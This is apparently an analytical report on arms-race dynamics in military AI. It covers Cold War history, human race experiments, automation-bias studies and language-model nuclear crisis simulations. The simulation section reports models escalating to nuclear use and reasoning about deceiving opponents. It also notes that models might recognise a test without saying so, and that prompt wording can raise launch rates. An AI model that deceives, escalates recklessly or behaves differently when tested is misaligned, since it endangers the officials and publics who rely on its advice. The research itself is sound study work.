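In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, pilots an electronic assistant, and the navy a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. The Soviet Union was the military rival, but officials also justified the programme by pointing to Japan, whose government had begun a ten-year project in 1982 to build "fifth generation" computers able to reason. Japan was an American ally, and its project was civilian. The project ended in 1992 without producing the revolution Washington had feared.

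DARPA accepted in its plan that defence against nuclear missiles might have to rely almost completely on automation, because people would be too slow. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new group of American engineers, objected that such software could not be made reliable, because nobody could rehearse the war it was meant for. The argument stayed largely theoretical. By 1987 DARPA's self-driving vehicle could follow a road, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light, and the agency soon abandoned it.

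Rivalry encouraged the agency to promise too much but led to little unsafe deployment, mainly because the systems did not work well enough to field. Armies that can buy working targeting software do not have this protection. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) had already imagined rival powers' war computers joining forces.

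### Two accidents blamed on haste

The best-known cases of a weapons race leading to accidents involve nuclear reactors, not computers. In October 1957 a fire in one of the two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, spread radioactive material across the country. The reactor made material for British bombs. The British government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop it, and hoped that a successful test would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again.

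To raise output, engineers had trimmed the metal fins that cooled the fuel cans. They had also loaded the reactor with cartridges of a flammable alloy to make tritium for the hydrogen bomb, and were waiting longer between the heatings that released energy stored in the graphite core. The fire started during one of these heatings. Operators had no detailed manual, and their thermometers were not in the hottest parts of the core. They believed the core was cooling too soon and heated it again, and the official inquiry blamed this second heating for the fire.

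The causal link is moderately strong. The demand for bomb material made the reactor more dangerous and overstretched a small staff. But the bad instruments and poorly understood graphite could have caused a fire in a slower programme too. Britain was also trying to beat a diplomatic deadline and impress an ally, so it was not simply racing Moscow. Despite the hurry, the chimneys were fitted with filters, which caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them when construction was already under way.

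K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine to carry ballistic missiles. The navy was clearly trying to catch up with the United States, which had sent its first such submarine on patrol in November 1960. On 4 July 1961, while K-19 was in the North Atlantic, one of its reactors lost its coolant. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so sailors built one from spare pipe in intense radiation. Eight of them died within weeks. The navy later fitted backup cooling to the other submarines of the class.

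The link with haste is stronger here than at Windscale, at least for the missing backup, which a navy in less of a hurry would have had time to add. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, blamed the rush to get the submarine to sea. But he was defending his crew and himself, and designers may also have left the backup out to save space or because they had so little experience. The cause of the leak is less clear. It was either careless welding or a botched pressure test, depending on the account, and both also happen in shipyards that are not part of an arms race.

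Reactors also fail when there is no military race. A reactor at Three Mile Island, a commercial American power station, partly melted down in 1979. A fair test would compare accident rates in hurried and unhurried programmes that used the same technology, but there are too few programmes to do this. Windscale and K-19 make it plausible that a race can lead to unsafe operation, but they do not show how often it does.

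### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had let a test scenario run on the live warning computers. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and called off the alert within minutes.

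On 3 June 1980, displays at US command posts showed 2 incoming missiles, then 200, and the numbers kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers saw that the figures made no sense and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed no missiles. A faulty chip costing less than a dollar had been putting 2s in messages where there should have been zeros. The false alarm recurred three days later.

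The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was harder to check. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warning, and ground radars could not yet have detected missiles that far away. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alarm as false because he distrusted the satellite system and reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles.

Petrov later said that the authorities had rushed the satellites into service before they were ready. If he was right, this is the clearest example in the record of haste making a controlling system unsafe, but the evidence rests largely on his own account. The American alarms had almost the opposite cause. The warning computers were out of date, and in 1979 there was no separate machine for tests. Government auditors criticised the effort to modernise them as slow and badly managed, at a time when the United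 States was racing to build missiles.

The race also added to the danger by leaving less time to question a warning. The main American radar network of the 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, according to Wainstein and colleagues. They also explain that bombers were useful in such a crisis because commanders could send them into the air on an uncertain warning and call them back, which they could not do with missiles. In 1979 and 1980, the Americans likewise began with steps they could undo, which gave them time to find the mistake. For automated systems, making the first steps reversible matters as much as having a person approve the last one.

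### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American intelligence warned that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. American satellites then began to photograph Soviet territory, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, fewer than the United States had.

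The United States nevertheless continued a race that had begun with a mistaken estimate, and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of that time, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, now publicly exposed as the weaker side, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then built enough at home to overtake the American total of land-based missiles by about 1970.

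This is the strongest historical support for the worry that talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence could start such a race. Rendall and colleagues compare today's technology companies to earlier groups that had inside information and an interest in exaggerating a foreign threat. The US government's alarm over Japan's computers in 1983 fits this pattern, although that mistake cost much less.

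### A short and uneven record

Sample's test contains 31 wars, and no two nuclear-armed great powers have ever fought a full-scale war with each other. Statistics about European armies before 1945 may therefore not apply to the United States, Russia and China. The history of controlling systems is even shorter. Historians know only a few of these systems well, and the record is biased towards those that went wrong, because historians rarely write about a warning computer that was delayed for another year of testing and then worked.

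Much of the evidence also comes from memory. Earnest was speaking some forty years after the events, and Zateyev, Yarynich and Petrov all had reasons to tell the story in a certain way. The record of false alarms is also biased towards those that ended safely, because one that started a nuclear war would have left few people to study it. We can therefore infer little from three safe outcomes about how likely the next false alarm is to end safely.

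Software is also harder to observe than missiles. Satellites could correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap because launch sites are large, take months to build and stay where they are. An army can copy a targeting program to every command post overnight, and a photograph of a command post will not show whether the program works. A mistaken belief about a rival's software could therefore last longer than the belief in the missile gap did. Any fault in the program can spread as quickly as the program itself, though a repair can spread just as fast if someone finds the fault in time.

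## Experiments and games with human players

Experimenters can run a simulated race repeatedly with volunteers and change one condition at a time, which historians cannot do with the few real races in military computing. However, the volunteers play for only a few pounds, so they have much less at stake than governments do.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as the heads of two rival companies in a race. The experiment is a simple version of the model of a race with many steps, which Han had earlier helped devise. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

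In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both played safe and 2 units if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

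Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The more rounds they had played unsafely, the higher the risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had played unsafely in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk.

The rules imply these expected earnings over nine rounds for players who never change course:

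| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, players face no real dilemma, because a player earns more by playing unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. When the maximum is 60 or 90 per cent, playing unsafe in every round against a safe rival is a mistake, but playing unsafe occasionally is very tempting. One unsafe round in nine is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. Even with a 90 per cent maximum, it carries only a 10 per cent risk and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

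Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, which covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, players chose the unsafe option about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk.

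When the risk was 10 per cent, they chose it 64 per cent of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in models that account for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and ran it later with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of its players, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

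### Copying a rival and falling behind

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that they chose it after seeing the results. If researchers try enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so an exploratory finding needs a new experiment to confirm it.

The study's clearest finding is that people tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. For a player who had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.61). A player who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would then do so about 65 per cent of the time. But in the preregistered statistical model, the odds were multiplied by only 1.3, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). That model allows for some pairs being more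 reckless than others throughout, and these differences may explain part of the apparent copying.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the model leaves out what the player did in the first round. For players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. This may be because people who often play unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their position from the effect of their habits.

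Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Unsafe deployment is defined by that comparison.

The risk in this game also fell only on the player who took it, so a careful player lost nothing when a reckless rival suffered a setback. This is more like a drone failing the army that uses it than a catastrophe shared by all sides. If their choices endangered everyone, people might be more cautious, or they might be less cautious because they reasoned, as states do in Tan's model, that holding back would not protect them from a rival's mistake.

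Older laboratory contests come closer to testing competition itself. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, which go back to the 1980s, people often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took more of the prize. These results are stronger evidence than the 2026 experiment that falling behind encourages risk-taking. The effect also varied with the rules of the contest, with gender and with whether a player had won or lost before. Few of these studies involved a race in which risky moves brought players closer to the finish while the danger built up. The closest precedent that Fernández Domingos and Han cite is a patent-race experiment that the economist Daniel Zizzo published in 2002.

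### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games give participants much more freedom than laboratory experiments do. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

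Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. Teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep their own choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The technologies on the chart lead to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, another dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

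In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked near the end to stop the leader from deploying such a system. These attacks were often cyber operations, but some games ended in open war, and in a few of those players used nuclear weapons. Losing players usually felt they had good reason to attack, because they had no guarantee that their country would remain independent if the other side won. Katzke and Futerman predicted preventive attacks for the same reason.

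Safety suffered as well. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent danger, even though many players already knew about the risks of advanced AI. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one of them usually cheated.

The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. The best prospects came from trust that players had built up over years, strict verification and a promise that each state could keep its own form of government. Facilitators also noticed that building up conventional forces often caused less instability than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because teams could see conventional forces growing, whereas cyber power could grow in secret.

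These observations are much weaker evidence than data from a controlled experiment. Three facilitators designed the game, refereed it and wrote about what they remembered. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they do not say how many games they mean by "quite a few". They never ran a version without a rival or with only one rule changed, so the sessions cannot show what caused the attacks.

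Some of the results may come from the game's rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments in the game usually reacted too late. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that it could be quick. The game was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and five of the sessions took place at conferences of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in those risks.

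Neither Russia nor the European Union had a team in the game. In early versions, Gruetzemacher and colleagues added actors that had no advanced AI and no authority over those that did, but found that these actors rarely changed the outcome. A Russian team might have changed it by threatening sabotage.

### When people follow a machine's advice

A human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Kahn and the former Pentagon official Horowitz, tested whether people do, using about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Sweden.

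Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. But these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error. People also came to the experiment with different backgrounds in AI, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

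People also followed advisers described as well tested more often than those still in testing. They preferred a human analyst to an AI when both were described as well tested, but preferred the AI when it was unfinished and the human was still in training.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where careful players could work out the right answer for themselves, the cadets made fewer than half as many errors:

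| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. An army should want its officers to consider testing, but they then depend on an honest account of how much testing a system has had. If a government in a hurry exaggerated the testing, it might mislead the most attentive officers in particular.

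Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better results, but accept that they have not proved it. The civilians took the test three years earlier than the cadets, came from nine countries and may have cared less about doing well. Neither background in AI nor accuracy in practice rounds predicted who made the errors.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of rounds, and call this algorithm aversion, or distrust of a machine that is right. They concede that people's confidence in their own answers could produce the same result. The figure probably also includes many people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, because the total number of rounds matches the number of all easy rounds with AI advice.

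Automation bias could be stronger in real targeting than in this task. Participants had to give their own answer before they heard the machine's, while an analyst using Maven sees an object that the software has already marked. The machine's advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave participants good reason to distrust it. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate. A more accurate targeting program could therefore make its users less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

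*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites much higher figures, from research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when the recommendations were wrong. The aircraft experiments are better evidence, because this is an opinion article that reports the figures second-hand. However, the experiments do not test errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

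Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that training, system design and an organisation's procedures can all reduce automation bias. Experiments could test a design in which analysts record their own view before they see the software's label. This extra step would take time, though, and saving time is a main reason for buying the software.

### What makes officers trust military AI

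Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers who were studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and were more senior than cadets. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, to show which features change people's judgments. In an article for Brookings, he describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI in this way.

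The officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise and left people some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success, and international oversight increased their trust. Lushenko says this contradicts earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically, and he cites a study of senior British officers that found largely similar results. If he is right about oversight, governments that treat international rules as an obstacle to fast adoption may be misjudging how those rules affect their own officers' trust in AI.

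However, a survey about an imaginary system doesn't show what officers would do with a real one under pressure. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) called it a serious problem that officers can approve technologies they do not trust.

Similarly, a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that American civilians may support AI technologies even when they doubt that they are trustworthy, according to PsyPost. Their reasons included fear of missing out and hope that later versions would be better. Both resemble arguments for fielding a military system early and improving it afterwards. But fear of missing out on a useful technology differs from fear of losing to a rival, and a government could feel the first without being in a race.

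### From players to governments

The aircraft task is the closest of these exercises to the real decision it represents. Horowitz and Kahn point out that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and these personnel may well have only seconds to accept or reject a machine's answer. But the only soldiers who took the test were American cadets. The larger survey included Russian and Chinese city dwellers, but their responses cannot show how Russian or Chinese officers would behave, since officers' training and the penalties they face for questioning a system may be very different.

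The race between volunteers is further from what governments do. Its players decided alone, within two minutes, for a bonus of at most £5. Governments decide through ministries, commanders and budget committees, which can slow down a reckless leader but can also keep a bad programme going after individuals begin to doubt it. The experiment makes it plausible that people take more risks when a rival does, but the 1.8-fold increase in odds is not an estimate of how China would respond to the United States.

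Role-players work in teams and negotiate, but most of those in Intelligence Rising were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. These players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. That may be accurate, or it may only show how such people imagine China. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. The game is more useful for discovering moves that planners have overlooked, such as a late attack by the losing side, than for judging how likely those moves are.

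An army's rules can also outweigh the judgement of the people it trains. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, those procedures can cause harm even when no individual is biased. A government that felt it was falling behind could adopt such procedures to save time, and tests of individual officers would not reveal the danger.

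## Crises simulated with language models

Armies have begun to take advice from language models, so researchers are testing the models as well as the officers who use them. They usually describe a crisis to a model, tell it that it leads or advises one of the countries involved, and record what it chooses. Researchers can run these simulations hundreds of times, whereas wargames with human experts are slow and expensive. Models can also play the enemy in exercises with human players. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) tested an AI opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic.

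### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model at a time control eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated early, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and none clearly de-escalated later. The countries also built up their armed forces in every scenario, including one that began without any attack, although they could have gained political stability by disarming.

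Models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, and GPT-3.5 launched them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose them about 7 per cent of the time, and its explanation for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with one small model and found that users could easily make it escalate less. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, and instructing it to consider de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but they did not measure whether the simulated countries still achieved their goals when they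 escalated less. A short instruction could probably also make a model more aggressive.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the best-known of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in February 2026. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that followed. Payne had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

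The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest for rare minerals, a feared first strike and a threat to overthrow the government. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced its own. It then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes moved a nuclear-level action up by one to three rungs without telling the opponent that the escalation was unintended.

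In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the rung for a tactical nuclear strike or a higher one, and in 76 per cent at least one side got as far as threatening a strategic attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung and the accident rule raised its move to all-out war. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, used this detail in its title to mock the headlines. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

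Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
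| Reached the rung for a tactical strike or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic attack or went higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Did roughly what it had announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 reached the rung for a tactical strike in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. On the last turn of the contest for minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Payne concludes that a model can seem restrained in one test and be very aggressive in another. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from that of the story. But the other two models' average level of escalation hardly changed, which suggests that the harsher stories did not make every model escalate more.

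### Deceiving and reading an opponent

Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when little was at stake. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. After one of its accidents, it wrote that the mistake might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini wrote "I know when I am performing for the cameras", and its announcements were unreliable at every level.

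Payne says that the models attempted deception spontaneously. The passages show that they can reason about deceiving an opponent, but the game's design encouraged this. The models had to announce and act separately, and to assess every turn how credible each side was. The game also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and Gemini was playing that leader when it wrote about the cameras. Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played.

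The models predicted their opponents fairly well in ordinary turns but badly near a deadline. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". The opponent, GPT-5.2, then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. But such threats rarely made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at the level of a tactical strike or higher, the figure was 14 or 18 per cent (Payne gives two counts).

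### How the rules affected the results

The scoring in Payne's game favoured escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a side that made concessions risked losing. A threat against cities earned little until one side had reached the rung for a tactical strike, so the scoring rewarded using nuclear weapons first. The models did not see the scoring values, but they saw who gained ground after each turn.

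The written scenarios also pushed the models toward escalation. All three cases of all-out war came from two of the seven scenarios. In one, the models read that success required decisive nuclear action, and in the other that "all options must be considered".

The figure of 95 per cent also covers more than deliberate strikes, so the share of games in which a model chose to attack a target with a nuclear weapon may be lower. Two of the rungs above a tactical strike are threats to attack cities, so a game could count towards the figure without any nuclear attack. The accident rule could also turn a threat into a strike that the model had not chosen.

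### Single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used neither scoring nor a long game. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 expert-written scenarios that named real countries. Each model answered each multiple-choice question five times. In crises, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

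These low figures are more consistent with Payne's than they seem, because each of his games contained many decisions. The games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 1 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 27 per cent of games would include it. A real crisis also involves many decisions, so a small risk in each can add up.

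Jensen and colleagues found that the models were inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias.

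The models also differed on arms control. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate in about 70 per cent of their answers, while GPT-5.2 and ERNIE cooperated in more than half of theirs. But the models could only accept or refuse. When the researchers let models write their own answers to a few of these questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 cases and proposed cooperation with conditions each time.

The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike against an enemy that could not retaliate. In one version, their side was already certain to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models launched most of the time in every language. An instruction to write out all its reasoning in English raised Claude's rate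 from 40 to 93 per cent. The instruction did not mention war or risk, so someone could add it without expecting it to affect launch decisions.

### Safety dilemmas written as games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests choices that could prevent a conflict, whereas simulated nuclear crises test what a model does once one has begun. GPT-5.1 wrote the paper's 1,535 short scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, using the structure of six classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must either accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, and Claude 4.5 Opus chose limits.

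Cobben and colleagues had 15 models each play against themselves, and counted a result as socially good if it gave the two players the highest combined payoff. Across the models, 61 per cent of results were socially good.

| Socially good results | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
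| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

More capable models were not consistently more cooperative. Wording again affected the results. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, socially good results fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, models made the selfish choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma 91 per cent of the time. Planners might therefore get more aggressive advice from a model if they reduce a crisis to a table of payoffs than if they describe what could happen to people.

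Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the stories to try to improve the results. A trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of socially good results by 31 points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points, and they did harm in Chicken, where models that heard the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent of games. The mediator's success is encouraging, but the researchers wrote into the stories that both sides trusted it, whereas rival governments would have to find a mediator they both trusted.

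A defence ministry might not want the model with the best score, because the score gives a rival's gains as much weight as one's own. A government that always cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma loses badly to one that does not. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, socially good results fell by 6 points on average, mostly to the disadvantage of the most cooperative models. If governments choose models by how well they do against a rival, competition could favour those that recommend accelerating.

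### Models and human experts

These results would mean more if people had faced the same choices. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played a crisis game in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that simulated whole teams in the same game. The teams advised an American president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

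GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. Payne oversimplifies this study by describing it as finding models significantly more aggressive than people.

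The models were worse at imitating disagreement, which can be what makes a group of human advisers useful. Their simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome.

The studies by Payne, Jensen et al., Touchent, and Cobben et al. did not test human players in the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that the newer models are more warlike than people. Human experts might also have climbed Payne's escalation ladder under the same scoring. Lamparth et al. cite earlier American wargames in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, but those programs were not language models.

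### Whether a simulated launch means anything

One objection is that the models may treat the exercise as fiction. Touchent found that several refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but chose freely when the strike was a move in an academic game. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) covers models' predictions during a real conflict involving Iran in March 2026. The models rated a nuclear detonation highly unlikely and nuclear threats plausible, though predicting what governments will do is different from advising one.

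There is also evidence against the objection. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions had real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, and the models escalated anyway. Cobben and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed a test and changed their answer to pass it, and found such signs in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This does not settle the question, because a model might notice a test without writing that down.

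The objection that results depend on prompts is stronger, and all these studies support it. A figure such as Payne's 95 per cent applies to one set of models, rules and instructions. But an army's own instructions could also change a model's advice unexpectedly. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system with the exact instructions, documents and tools its users will have. An army that hurried a new model into service might test it without them.

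No government has let a language model decide on nuclear war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia, China and France, have said that people will stay in control of that decision. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agreed that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions.

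An adviser can influence a leader's decision by choosing which options to present and how dangerous to make the enemy look. Rivera and colleagues warn that busy officials could come to follow a model's proposals with little thought, which would in practice leave the decisions to the model. Automation bias makes this more likely. The problem is also harder to notice because models answer inconsistently, and an official who asks only once will not know that the model might have recommended something quite different if asked again.

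## Official documents and spending: the United States and China

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each model in the form its users will have, and the deadline leaves little time for that. It is part of a six-page order from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. The order is the plainest public American statement of how the department weighs speed against risk.

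### The order to accelerate

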